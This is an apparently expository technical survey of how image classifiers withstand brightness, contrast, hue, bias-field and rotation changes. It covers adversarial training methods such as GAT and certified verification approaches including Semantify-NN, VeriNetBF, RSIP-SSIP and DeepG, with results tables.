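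Yin and colleagues proposed that noise training teaches a network to ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones, which leaves it more exposed when something disturbs the low ones. They tested this in several ways:

- They added a single wave of fixed strength to each image and repeated this for every frequency. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained networks did far better at high frequencies and slightly worse at the very lowest.
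- They added random noise restricted to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either noise-trained network.
- They trained a network behind a filter that removes high frequencies, without adding any noise. Its accuracy was 69.2 per cent under contrast changes and 81.9 per cent under fog, both well below the ordinary network's.

I find the filter experiment the most convincing, because it produces the same weakness without noise training.

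But frequency isn't all that matters. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as fog. If only frequency mattered, this should have helped against fog, but accuracy under the heaviest fog fell from 74.3 to 46.3 per cent. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of a photograph's content. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset and architecture as well as the training method.

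AutoAugment's 95.3 per cent shows that ordinary contrast changes are not hard to learn, even without contrast operations in the training mixture, but it doesn't measure how the network would do if someone searched for the worst contrast change.

### How often brightness and contrast attacks succeed

*TSS*, a paper on robustness guarantees (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021), gives success rates for brightness and contrast attacks of 91.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 71 to 100 per cent on ImageNet, but neither figure seems to measure how often the attacks succeed.

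For CIFAR-10 they cite *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, in which Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) changed hue and saturation but held brightness fixed. They tried up to 1,000 random colour shifts per image, over the whole colour wheel. Under this attack, Mądry and colleagues' noise-trained network was 8.4 per cent accurate, an error rate of 91.6 per cent. An ordinary network was 5.7 per cent accurate, so noise training barely helped. Training on randomly colour-shifted images raised accuracy under the attack to 69.1 per cent.

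The source cited for ImageNet is *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced the corruption benchmarks. Its contrast column does run from 71 to 100, but these numbers are error rates as a percentage of the error rate of AlexNet, an early convolutional network that scores 100 by definition.

An attack's success rate depends mostly on how much the attacker may change the image. The next table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that the classifier got wrong after an attack. The first four rows come from *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022), and the last two are calculated from accuracies that Li and colleagues measured on 500 images per dataset.

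| Allowed change | Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±0.2 | Ordinary | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| Brightness ±0.2 | L-infinity adversarial | 11.7 | 14.6 |
| Contrast ±30% | Ordinary | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| Contrast ±30% | L-infinity adversarial | 8.4 | 10.8 |
| Brightness ±0.4 | Ordinary | 52 | 75 |
| Brightness ±0.4 and contrast ±40% | Ordinary | 89 | 100 |

A 30 per cent contrast change on its own is a weak attack on an ordinary network. Noise training makes it about five times as successful on CIFAR-10 and nearly twice as successful on ImageNet. These increases are better evidence that noise training does harm than the averages on CIFAR-10-C. The last two rows may overstate the danger, because Li and colleagues did not clip the pixel values after the change, so some pixels can be brighter than white.

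### Generalized adversarial training

If noise training covers the wrong set of changes, the obvious remedy is to train on the right one. Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations*, and Hsiung and colleagues developed it further the next year. Their method, generalized adversarial training (GAT), applies several changes to each training image in sequence:

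- hue: a shift anywhere on the colour wheel
- saturation: a factor from 0.7 to 1.3
- brightness: a shift from −0.2 to 0.2
- contrast: a factor from 0.7 to 1.3
- rotation: an angle from −10 to 10 degrees
- pixel noise: up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet

Each of the first five has a single parameter δ with a range from a to b. The search starts at a random value and repeats

δ ← clip( δ + s · sign(∂L/∂δ) ), with s = 2.5(b − a)/(2T)

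where "clip" keeps δ between a and b, and T is the number of steps, seven in training and ten in testing. This is PGD on one number, so the gradient only decides whether to move up or down. For contrast in training, each step changes the factor by about 0.11. Once the search has settled one parameter, it passes the changed image on to the next attack.

The order in which attacks are applied changes the result. With a contrast factor of 1.3 and a brightness shift of 0.2, a pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.85 if contrast is applied first and 0.91 if brightness is. Six attacks have 720 possible orders, and Hsiung and colleagues also use gradients to choose among them. They keep a table of weights, with one row for each position and one column for each attack, in which every row and column sums to 1. At each position they blend the results of all six attacks according to the weights, then use the gradient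 of the loss to decide which weights to raise. After adjusting and rescaling the table, they read off the best single order and run the attacks again, for up to five rounds. Choosing the order this way reduced a noise-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.7 per cent, compared with 10.8 per cent for random orders.

### What it gained and what it cost

These CIFAR-10 results are the percentages of images that ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified correctly. "Five" means all the changes except pixel noise, in a scheduled order, and "six" adds the noise.

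| Training | Clean | Hue | Brightness | Contrast | Noise | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 81.8 | 92.1 | 93.7 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity adversarial | 87.0 | 70.8 | 77.0 | 79.9 | 53.5 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| GAT, scheduled | 82.1 | 80.6 | 80.4 | 79.5 | 46.6 | 66.6 | 21.8 |

GAT did much better than noise training on the combinations. Under contrast changes alone, it did no better than noise training, and the ordinary network scored 14 points higher than both. Contrast changes lower GAT's accuracy only slightly, but its accuracy on clean images is already much lower than the ordinary network's.

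GAT's clean accuracy was 5 points lower than with noise training and 13 points lower than with ordinary training. Its accuracy under noise was 7 points lower than with noise training. The pattern was similar on ImageNet, where accuracy under the five changes was 20.6 per cent with ordinary training, 9.0 with noise training and 38.9 with GAT, and clean accuracy was 76.1, 62.4 and 60.0 respectively. Much of the drop in clean accuracy from ordinary training to GAT probably comes from the pixel noise, since Hsiung and colleagues start from a noise-trained network and keep noise in the mixture. None of their comparison networks trains on the five other changes without noise, so the results can't confirm this. Someone who cares about lighting but not about pixel noise might be better off with ordinary training and good augmentation.

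It's also unclear how much the gradient search contributes during training. To save time, Tsai and colleagues used random values for the semantic changes in training, and their best network, a WideResNet-34, kept 64.0 per cent accuracy under the five changes. The later version used gradient steps and kept 67.8 per cent on the same architecture, against an attack with twice as many steps. But Hsiung and colleagues got only 47.5 per cent when they ran ordinary adversarial training on images to which they had applied random semantic changes in advance. A fixed set of altered images offers less variety than new draws for every batch, which may explain part of the gap.

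Gradients do seem useful here for attacking a finished network. Hsiung and colleagues' search takes about 250 steps, with ten steps for each of five parameters from five starting points, while a grid with ten values for each parameter has 100,000 points. Their search also fooled more images than the grid searches they tried. The result was the opposite for rotations and shifts, where grid search did far better than gradients.

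The search still misses some inputs that fool the network. When Hsiung and colleagues adjusted all the parameters at once, the scheduled attack with five changes fooled 30.9 per cent of the ordinary network's correctly classified images, compared with 53.6 per cent when they adjusted them one at a time. Letting the search continue after its first success lowered the success rate by about two points, so it sometimes finds an error and then moves away from it. GAT's 66.6 per cent is therefore only an upper limit on its true robust accuracy under these changes, and the method doesn't prove a lower limit.

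Training the CIFAR-10 network in the table with GAT took about 28 hours on eight V100 GPUs, and training on ImageNet with random orders took three days on 64 V100s. Searching for combined changes takes a lot of computation, even without proving robustness.

### Newer and larger networks

The weakness to colour changes persists. *The Shape of Events* (2026) compares nine networks while rotating the hue of the whole image around the colour wheel in steps of 36 degrees. The adversarially trained network lost the most accuracy. The paper's explanation, similar to the one based on frequency, is that noise training suppresses fine texture, which may leave the network more dependent on colour. A network trained on images with altered textures to encourage it to recognise objects by shape was about as sensitive to hue as the baseline.

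The evidence on model size is more limited than these results on training method. Among Hsiung and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the larger WideResNet-34 was slightly easier to fool than ResNet-50. Contrast attacks succeeded 2.9 per cent of the time against WideResNet-34 and 1.6 per cent against ResNet-50, while brightness attacks succeeded 5.3 and 3.3 per cent of the time. The counts for larger vision-language models in the previous section combine many kinds of change, so they don't show whether size or pretraining helps against contrast and colour changes in particular.

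## Certified training against lighting changes: how interval bounds discard the structure

After generalized adversarial training, a lighting change that the search never tried may still fool the network, and ruling that out requires a verifier. Most verifiers let each network input vary independently within its own interval and try to prove that the network's answer never changes. A contrast change moves all the pixels together, so it doesn't fit this form directly, but a small addition to the network makes it fit.

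### A layer in front of the network

Take one image x and treat the contrast change α and the brightness change β as the inputs. Before clipping, pixel i of the altered image is

zᵢ = xᵢ·α + β + xᵢ

A change in contrast and brightness can be written as an affine layer with two inputs. The weights for pixel i are xᵢ and 1, and the bias is xᵢ. Two ReLUs per pixel then clip the result, and the classifier follows unchanged. The combined network takes two numbers where a CIFAR-10 classifier takes 3,072 pixel values. Limiting contrast changes to 30 per cent and brightness changes to 0.2 defines a two-dimensional box of inputs, which any verifier for norm-bounded perturbations can handle. Every image needs its own layer because the weights contain the image's pixel values.

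In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) trace the encoding to work from 2018. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) turned it into a general tool, Semantify-NN, with layers for hue, saturation, lightness, brightness with contrast, and rotation.

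Hue shows how far ReLUs can go. Let positions on the colour wheel run from 0 to 6, and write σₖ(h) for ReLU(h − k). The red part of a colour then follows

φ(h) = 1 − σ₁(h) + σ₂(h) + σ₄(h) − σ₅(h)

This function equals 1 up to h = 1, falls to 0 at h = 2, stays there until h = 4, and equals 1 again from h = 5 onward. Green and blue follow the same curve, shifted along the hue wheel. The actual red value is d·φ(h) + m, where d and m depend only on the pixel's saturation and lightness, which a hue shift does not change. Shifting the hue of pure red by 1.5, a quarter of the wheel, gives half red and full green, which the layer reproduces exactly.

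Rotation has no such exact form. The share that one old pixel contributes to one new pixel is zero for most angles and rises and falls within a narrow range. Semantify-NN encloses this curve between two straight lines, which fit badly unless the range of angles being verified is tiny.

### What the layer gains

Mohapatra and colleagues searched, for each of 200 test images, for the largest change that a linear-bound verifier could prove safe against one randomly chosen wrong class. For comparison, they also calculated how much each pixel's value can change and gave the verifier only those ranges, with no layer in front of the network. The table shows the averages for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the smallest change at which a grid search fooled the network, so no correct proof can go much beyond it.

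| Change | One radius for all pixels | One radius per pixel | Layer in front | Layer and splitting | Grid attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (degrees) | 0.4 | 2.8 | 24 | 108 | 118 |
| Saturation | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| Lightness | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |

Each pixel covers about the same range in "one radius per pixel" and "layer in front". The layer adds only the constraint that the pixels move together, which makes the provable change about nine times larger for hue and saturation and 40 times larger for lightness. Splitting the range closes most of the remaining gap. For a single colour parameter, a verifier can therefore already prove most of what is true of ordinary networks with no robust training.

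Results for rotation were weaker. For the same network, using the layer alone gave proofs only up to 0.008 degrees. Mohapatra and colleagues estimated that plain splitting would need around 40,000 pieces, so they added implicit splitting, a variant that needs less computation. It computes each neuron's range separately for every small piece of the angle range, then merges those ranges into one. All the pieces then share one set of straight lines for the ReLUs, so the most computationally demanding step runs only once. With 100 implicit pieces inside each half-degree interval, the proofs reached 10.7 degrees on average, while the grid attack needed 30.8 degrees to succeed. For a fully connected network on MNIST, implicit splitting raised the proven angle from 0.6 to 46.2 degrees, compared with 51.4 for the attack.

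Implicit splitting can't replace real splitting, for a reason that also explains why lighting is easier than rotation. When a verifier proves a set of images safe in a single pass, it finds linear functions of the pixels that bound the scores and keep the right class ahead. A linear function's value at the average of two images is the average of its values at those images, so the right class stays ahead for the average too. Mohapatra and colleagues use this property to prove that a single pass always covers every weighted average of the images in the set. The average of two differently rotated threes can look like an eight. If a classifier correctly labels that average an eight, no single pass can prove both threes safe.

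Lighting changes do not have this problem because, if no pixel values are clipped, the average of an image at contrast 0.8 and the same image at contrast 1.2 is the image at contrast 1.0, which is already in the set.

The same encoding works for other changes that are linear in their parameters. Brückner and Lomuscio use it for blur, sharpening and camera shake, each of which replaces a pixel by a weighted sum of its neighbours. A number z between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the effect, from no change to full. For a short diagonal shake, the centre pixel has weight 1 − 2z/3 and its two diagonal neighbours have weight z/3 each. Each new pixel value is linear in z, so the layer in front needs only one input. An older method, which lets every pixel vary independently between the lowest and highest value nearby, verified nothing on their networks. The one-input encoding certified most of the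 properties for small kernels and weak effects.

### Bias fields and VeriNetBF

Real lighting is seldom uniform. A lamp brightens one side of a scene, and a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner with an uneven field makes part of a scan darker. A bias field models this by multiplying each pixel by a smooth function of its position, a polynomial:

B(u, v) = Σ aₜ,ₛ · uᵗ · vˢ, with t and s from 0 to k

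Here u and v are the pixel's vertical and horizontal positions as fractions of the image size, and k is the order. With a constant coefficient of 1, a coefficient of −0.3 on v and zeros elsewhere, the left edge keeps its brightness and the right edge drops to 70 per cent. An order-zero field is a single number. Multiplying by it changes the contrast, and adding it changes the brightness. Whatever the order, the altered pixel is linear in the coefficients, so the layer in front is again affine. A third-order field has 16 coefficients, so the layer has 16 inputs.

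*Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021) describes VeriNetBF, which adds this encoding, GPU support and splitting of the coefficient ranges to an existing verifier, VeriNet. VeriNetBF handled networks with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLUs, trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the fastMRI collection of scans.

Because the encoding produces an ordinary verification problem, other tools can solve it without any code for lighting. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, by Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), describes a contest whose benchmarks included CIFAR-10 networks preceded by a 16-input bias-field layer. VeriNet, running on a GPU, came third of eleven tools. The two tools ahead of it, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, also run linear bound propagation on GPUs, and both entered every benchmark. The other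 eight ran on CPU-only machines that cost about the same per hour or less. The leading tools also had better algorithms, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the hardware.

Researchers have since applied the approach to medical imaging. VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial for the verifier NNV, covers bias fields and contrast changes in scans. Its procedure first tests the original image and the two images at the ends of the pixel ranges, then runs the full analysis only if the network classifies all three correctly.

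### Why IBP cannot tell brightness from noise

Once the layer is added, any certified training method for pixel noise can run on the longer network to train against lighting changes. But Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, show that methods relying on interval bound propagation discard the structure of those changes.

Their theorem concerns a brightness shift a between −λ and λ, without clipping. IBP gives exactly the same bounds on the network's scores for this one-parameter change as for arbitrary noise of up to λ on every pixel.

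The proof needs only the first layer. That layer computes x + a·1, where 1 is a column of ones, so its weight matrix W is that column and its bias is x. The input interval has centre 0 and radius λ. The IBP rule for an affine layer gives

μ′ = W·0 + x = x,  r′ = |W|·λ = λ for every pixel

Pixel i therefore gets the interval from xᵢ − λ to xᵢ + λ, the same as under noise. IBP passes only intervals from one layer to the next, so every later layer computes the same bounds in both cases.

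Each pixel's interval is exact on its own. What disappears is the fact that all the pixels share one value of a. A neuron that computes x₁ − x₂ shows how much this matters. If the shift is at most 0.1 and the two pixels start at p₁ and p₂, the neuron's true value is

(p₁ + a) − (p₂ + a) = p₁ − p₂

whatever a is. IBP sees two independent intervals of radius 0.1 and allows the value to move by 0.2 either way. Linear bound propagation carries p₁ + a and p₂ + a as functions of a, subtracts them, and gets p₁ − p₂ exactly.

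The error then grows. If p₁ − p₂ = 0.15 and a ReLU follows, the true output is always 0.15. IBP computes an input range of −0.05 to 0.35 for the ReLU, and so an output range of 0 to 0.35. It passes this range to the next layer, where the error combines with those of other neurons.

For a neuron with weights wᵢ, a brightness shift of up to λ changes the true value by at most λ·|Σwᵢ|, but IBP allows a change of λ·Σ|wᵢ|. A simple edge detector, with a column of three weights of −1 and a column of three weights of +1, has a sum of 0 and a sum of absolute values of 6. A brightness shift therefore doesn't change its value, but IBP at λ = 0.1 allows a change of 0.6. Training with linear bounds favors first-layer filters whose positive and negative weights cancel, which is a sensible way to ignore brightness. Cancellation doesn't tighten IBP's bounds, so training with IBP can only shrink them at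 that neuron by making the weights smaller, which also weakens the network's response to real edges.

Training a network with IBP against brightness shifts thus amounts to training it against pixel noise of the same size. This is hopeless for a shift of 0.3, because noise that large can erase much of an image.

Henriksen and Lomuscio prove the theorem for brightness only and argue that higher orders behave similarly. The same calculation supports their argument for contrast. For a contrast change of up to λ, the weight for pixel i is xᵢ, so IBP lets the pixel move independently by up to λ·xᵢ. Black pixels stay fixed and white ones move by up to λ, but IBP still discards the link between pixels.

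Clipping pixel values to between 0 and 1 does not loosen IBP's bounds if it is written in a suitable form. When it is written as ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), IBP bounds the two terms independently, so a pixel between 0.9 and 1.1 gets the range 0.8 to 1.1 after clipping. Henriksen and Lomuscio use the equivalent form 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(z)), for which IBP gives the correct range of 0.9 to 1.

### Training with linear bounds: RSIP-SSIP

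CROWN-IBP, a leading method for certified training against pixel noise, uses IBP to compute each ReLU's input range and then CROWN's backward substitution to compute the final bounds on the scores. The input ranges determine the two lines that enclose each ReLU in a linear bound. Henriksen and Lomuscio call the backward part reversed symbolic interval propagation (RSIP) and the whole method RSIP-IBP. The IBP part is the weak point for lighting changes, because the enclosing lines are poor when the input ranges are.

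Running the backward method for every layer would fix this, but it means a new backward pass for each layer of ReLUs. Their method, RSIP-SSIP, uses standard symbolic interval propagation (SSIP) instead, which carries the linear functions forward from the input in one sweep. Their toolkit, ROBNET, treats each batch of training images as follows:

1. It builds a bias-field layer and a clipping layer for every image in the batch. All the images share the classifier's weights.
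2. It runs IBP through the network to get a first range for every neuron.
3. It runs SSIP, which gives each neuron a lower and an upper linear function of the 16 coefficients. Their extreme values give a second range, and ROBNET keeps the tighter end of the two ranges on each side.
4. It draws the enclosing lines for every ReLU and runs RSIP backwards to get an upper bound on each wrong class's score minus the right class's score.
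5. It adds up the positive bounds. This sum is the robust loss, and it is zero for an image that the bounds already prove safe. Images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation contribute nothing.
6. It multiplies the robust loss by a weight, adds the ordinary loss on the clean image, and adjusts the classifier's weights by gradient descent through all of these steps.

One forward calculation of this kind costs on the order of

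(n_b + 2nᵢ + 3) · F

where F is the cost of an ordinary pass through the network, nᵢ the number of inputs and n_b the number of bounds at the output. SSIP needs two functions per neuron, each with nᵢ coefficients and a constant, and computing each of these numbers takes as much work as an ordinary pass. That makes 2(nᵢ + 1) passes. RSIP adds n_b, and the clean image adds one.

With 16 coefficients and ten classes, the total is 45 passes. For pixel noise on CIFAR-10, nᵢ is 3,072 and the total is 6,157. Memory would also be a problem, because at four bytes per number, storing the functions for 62,000 ReLUs takes about 1.5 gigabytes per image with 3,072 inputs, compared with about 8 megabytes with 16. Keeping the parameters as inputs therefore preserves the link between pixels and makes the bounds that can use this link practical to compute.

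### What the radius means

Henriksen and Lomuscio tested third-order multiplicative fields. The constant coefficient ranges from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and each of the other 15 from −ε/15 to ε/15. A pixel's factor therefore ranges from 1 − 2ε to 1 + 2ε at the corner where both positions are 1, but only from 1 − ε to 1 + ε at the opposite corner, where every term except the constant is zero.

They list radii ε from 1 to 40 without a unit. These can't be plain numbers, because at ε = 1 every coefficient could be zero, which turns any image black. A network can't tell ten classes apart on black images, yet they certify 81.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at that setting. The radii are most likely percentages, so the competition benchmark's ε of 0.06 would be 6 on their scale, and a radius of 40 would let the constant factor range from 0.6 to 1.4. The unit could also be 1/255, as is usual for pixel noise,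 and the range would then be only 0.84 to 1.16. The comparison between the two training methods is valid either way, but the size of the lighting change that the networks provably withstand is uncertain by a factor of about two and a half.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The main network had seven layers, 62,000 ReLUs and 2.5 million parameters. Henriksen and Lomuscio trained it normally for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), then for 100 epochs while increasing the radius from zero to its target, and then for 100 more at lower learning rates. They certified every network with RSIP-SSIP bounds, including those trained with RSIP-IBP, so the difference can't come from a weaker verifier. The table gives clean and certified accuracy in per cent for networks trained with a loss weight of 1.

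| Radius | Ordinary | RSIP-IBP | RSIP-SSIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.9 / 65.7 | 78.1 / 77.8 | 81.6 / 81.3 |
| 5 | 82.9 / 41.2 | 72.1 / 71.3 | 81.0 / 78.5 |
| 10 | 82.9 / 5.7 | 66.8 / 64.9 | 79.6 / 75.1 |
| 20 | 82.9 / 0.0 | 54.8 / 49.6 | 78.7 / 70.2 |
| 40 | 82.9 / 0.0 | 46.3 / 35.2 | 76.6 / 62.9 |

At radius 40, RSIP-SSIP certified 62.9 per cent of images and RSIP-IBP 35.2 per cent. Most of this gap comes from clean accuracy, which was 76.6 per cent for RSIP-SSIP and 46.3 per cent for RSIP-IBP. Of the images that each network classified correctly, the bounds certified 82 per cent for RSIP-SSIP and 76 per cent for RSIP-IBP. The IBP-trained network's lower clean accuracy is what one would expect from the theorem if its training in effect required resistance to large pixel noise.

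Since a different loss weight can change the balance between clean and certified accuracy, Henriksen and Lomuscio also varied it from 0.25 to 4 at radius 40. RSIP-SSIP was ahead on both measures at every setting. Raising its weight from 0.25 to 4 increased certified accuracy from 58.6 to 66.1 per cent and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 76.7 and 76.6 per cent, so a still higher weight might have done better. RSIP-IBP stayed between 30.6 and 35.2 per cent. The difference of 31 points that the paper advertises is between the best setting of each method. (One sentence of the paper's summary swaps the names of the two methods, but the tables are clear.)

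The gap also grew with the size of the network. These are the results at radius 40 with a loss weight of 1:

| ReLUs | Ordinary | RSIP-IBP | RSIP-SSIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 75.6 / 9.5 | 51.2 / 41.2 | 72.5 / 56.4 |
| 62,000 | 82.9 / 0.0 | 46.3 / 35.2 | 76.6 / 62.9 |
| 230,000 | 85.9 / 0.0 | 44.8 / 34.3 | 79.2 / 65.9 |

With RSIP-IBP, a larger network was worse in both respects, while with RSIP-SSIP it was better in both.

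The zeros for ordinary training mean that the bounds, computed once over the whole range, proved nothing, not that a lighting change fools the network on every image. Hsiung and colleagues' search over uniform contrast changes, for example, rarely fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Bias fields allow many more changes, but Henriksen and Lomuscio ran no attack on their networks, so we don't know how much of the 13.7-point gap between clean and certified accuracy reflects real errors. They also didn't compare their method with plain augmentation. A natural comparison would be a network trained on randomly lit images and then certified by a verifier that splits the coefficient ranges.

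### Results on brain scans

The second dataset has 7,023 MRI brain scan slices, each 128×128 pixels, in four classes. The network has 311,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters.

| Radius | Ordinary | RSIP-IBP | RSIP-SSIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8 / 97.7 | 98.2 / 98.1 | 97.6 / 97.5 |
| 5 | 97.8 / 89.2 | 97.1 / 95.6 | 97.9 / 96.6 |
| 10 | 97.8 / 17.4 | 97.2 / 92.1 | 97.9 / 96.1 |
| 20 | 97.8 / 1.4 | 95.3 / 71.2 | 98.0 / 94.0 |
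| 40 | 97.8 / 0.0 | 87.4 / 44.3 | 97.4 / 96.6 |

RSIP-IBP was slightly ahead at radius 1, where the looseness of its bounds hardly matters. At radius 40, RSIP-SSIP certified more than twice as many images as RSIP-IBP and lost almost no clean accuracy.

Its certified accuracy was higher at radius 40 than at radius 20, although the larger set contains the smaller one. This is possible because each row is a separately trained network. The result suggests that someone who needs a guarantee at radius 20 should train at 40, but the difference may be chance, since the results include no repeated runs.

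These findings contrast with results for pixel noise, where, as Henriksen and Lomuscio acknowledge, tighter bounds have sometimes produced worse networks. When the pixels share a few parameters, IBP's bounds are much looser relative to the true range of outputs, so tightening them helps more.

### The part played by the GPU

All the training ran on one RTX 3090, a graphics card sold for gaming. The table gives seconds per epoch.

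| Network | Ordinary | RSIP-IBP | RSIP-SSIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6,000 ReLUs | 29 | 99 | 138 |
| CIFAR-10, 62,000 ReLUs | 30 | 97–137 | 253–273 |
| CIFAR-10, 230,000 ReLUs | 31 | 149 | 703 |
| MRI, 311,000 ReLUs | 5 | 59–63 | 136–145 |

For the middle network, RSIP-SSIP took eight to nine times as long as ordinary training, far less than the 45 passes in the formula suggest. Its 200 robust epochs took only about 14 hours. Ordinary training took about 30 seconds per epoch at every CIFAR-10 network size, which suggests that it left much of the GPU free for the extra calculations. For the largest CIFAR-10 network, the ratio rose to 23, and Henriksen and Lomuscio suspect that RSIP-SSIP had reached the GPU's limit.

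ROBNET's bound calculations come from VeriNet, but Henriksen and Lomuscio had to change them considerably to process a whole batch of images in parallel on the GPU. They found this essential for efficient training, though they give no times without it. On the same GPU, IBP's certified accuracy at radius 40 was still 28 points lower than RSIP-SSIP's, though RSIP-SSIP took two to three times as much computing time.

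A fast enough machine could in principle compensate for IBP's loose bounds by splitting the parameter range. With a single brightness parameter, cutting the range into ten pieces reduces the noise that IBP in effect assumes to a tenth. But IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes for each piece, or about 20 passes in total, while the formula for RSIP-SSIP with one input gives 15. With the 16 coefficients of a third-order field, halving every range produces 65,536 pieces. Yang and colleagues nevertheless chose interval bounds for training against rotations, where the image is not a linear function of the angle.

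## Verifying a rotation with DeepG: tight bounds at minutes per image

Rotation has no exact encoding like the one for contrast changes and bias fields, so a verifier has to enclose the rotated images in a simpler set. How tightly that set fits limits what the verifier can prove.

### The curve and the box around it

Rotating a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image by 10 degrees moves the midpoint of each side of the image by 2.8 pixels, so rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction move it over a range of 5.6 pixels. If a boundary between black and white areas crosses that range, the pixel at the midpoint can take almost any value.

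An L-infinity ball has one radius for all pixels, so the pixel that changes most sets its size. If a single pixel goes from black to white, the radius has to be 1, and a ball of radius 1 contains every possible image. Only tiny rotations fit into the usual ball of radius 8/255. Next to a black-and-white boundary, moving the source point by one pixel can change the value by 1, so a rotation of just 0.11 degrees can change a pixel at the middle of the image's edge by 8/255.

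A box with a separate interval for each pixel fits better, but it still consists mostly of images that no rotation produces. If 100 pixels each switch once from black to white as the angle grows, the rotated images show at most 101 black-and-white patterns in those pixels, while the box contains all 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Nearly all of these patterns have speckled outlines, and a proof that uses the box has to cover every one.

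### How DeepG bounds one pixel

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, keep the link between the pixels by bounding each pixel with straight lines in the angle φ:

a·φ + b ≤ pixel(φ) ≤ c·φ + d

Their tool, DeepG, hands the lines to DeepPoly, which carries the shared φ through the network. DeepG first cuts the range of angles into pieces, and for each pixel and each piece it finds the lower line as follows:

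1. It samples angles at random and computes the pixel's value at each.
2. It looks for the line that stays at or below every sampled value and has the smallest average gap to them. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard solvers can solve exactly. The line may still rise above the true curve between samples.
3. It bounds how far the line rises above the curve anywhere in the piece. If the error (line minus curve) has a slope of at most L in either direction, then on an interval of width w it is at most the error at the midpoint plus L·w/2. DeepG splits the interval with the highest bound and repeats this until the bound is within a tolerance ε of the largest error it has found.
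4. It lowers the whole line by that bound.

The upper line works the same way in reverse. With several parameters, such as an angle and a scale factor, the lines become planes.

DeepG computes the slope bound L by running automatic differentiation on intervals instead of single numbers. Batten and colleagues bound the derivative separately in every grid cell that the source point can pass through and take the most extreme value. This gives a valid L even though the pixel's curve has kinks, because their proof doesn't require the derivative to exist there.

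### One pixel worked through

Suppose a pixel's value is 0.2 from 0 to 4 degrees of rotation, rises by 0.15 per degree to 0.8 at 8 degrees, and stays there up to 10 degrees. (A real pixel's curve would also bend slightly between kinks.) Suppose also that DeepG samples the angles 2, 3, 6 and 8 degrees, where the values are 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

The best lower line for these samples passes through the second and third:

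0.1φ − 0.1

At 4 degrees the line 0.1φ − 0.1 is at 0.3 but the pixel is at 0.2, so the line is too high to be a valid lower bound. The error, meaning the line's height above the pixel value, changes by at most 0.1 per degree. It is 0.05 at the midpoint, 5 degrees, so a first bound on the maximum error is 0.05 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.55. Splitting the range in half lowers this bound to 0.2, and further splits bring it close to the true maximum of 0.1. Lowering the line by 0.1 gives 0.1φ − 0.2, which is a valid lower bound for every angle in the range. The upper line starts as 0.1φ and has to rise by 0.2, because the pixel is at 0.2 at zero degrees.

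The two lines are 0.4 apart, while the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 is 0.6 wide. With more samples, DeepG would have found a better upper line, 0.075φ + 0.2, which reduces the average gap to 0.275. Balunović and colleagues prove that as the number of samples grows, DeepG's lines approach the best possible ones to within the tolerance ε.

Splitting the range tightens the lines more than the interval. If DeepG cuts the range at 4 and 8 degrees, the lines fit this pixel exactly on all three pieces, but the interval for the middle piece is still 0.6 wide. For a real pixel, halving a piece reduces the gap between the lines to about a quarter wherever the curve is smooth, but only halves the width of the interval.

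In practice DeepG needs few samples. In a test with rotations of up to 2 degrees and scaling of up to 5 per cent, 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.01 took 1.2 seconds and certified 96.5 per cent of images. Using 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001 took 46 seconds and certified 98.2 per cent. Loosening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.1 saved only a tenth of a second and cut the share certified to 54.8 per cent.

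### What the tighter bounds prove

DeepG treats the whole transformation, including interpolation, as one function of the angle. Balunović and colleagues also tried computing linear bounds for each addition and multiplication in turn, which adds error at every step. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, this certified 14 per cent of images, while DeepG certified 90 per cent. For scaling by up to 4 per cent, the figures were 23 and 75 per cent. Interval bounds certified no images in either case.

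The main experiments used 100 test images per dataset. The table converts the published percentages to numbers of images. "Fooled" means that at least one of 100 random transformations changed the network's answer. The times come from Yang and colleagues, who reran DeepG on a machine with a 24-core Xeon processor and an A100 GPU.

| Transformation | Correct | Fooled | Proved with intervals | Proved by DeepG | Seconds per image |
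|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 98 | 0 | 7 | 86 | 19 |
| MNIST, shifts of 2 pixels | 100 | 1 | 0 | 77 | 368 |
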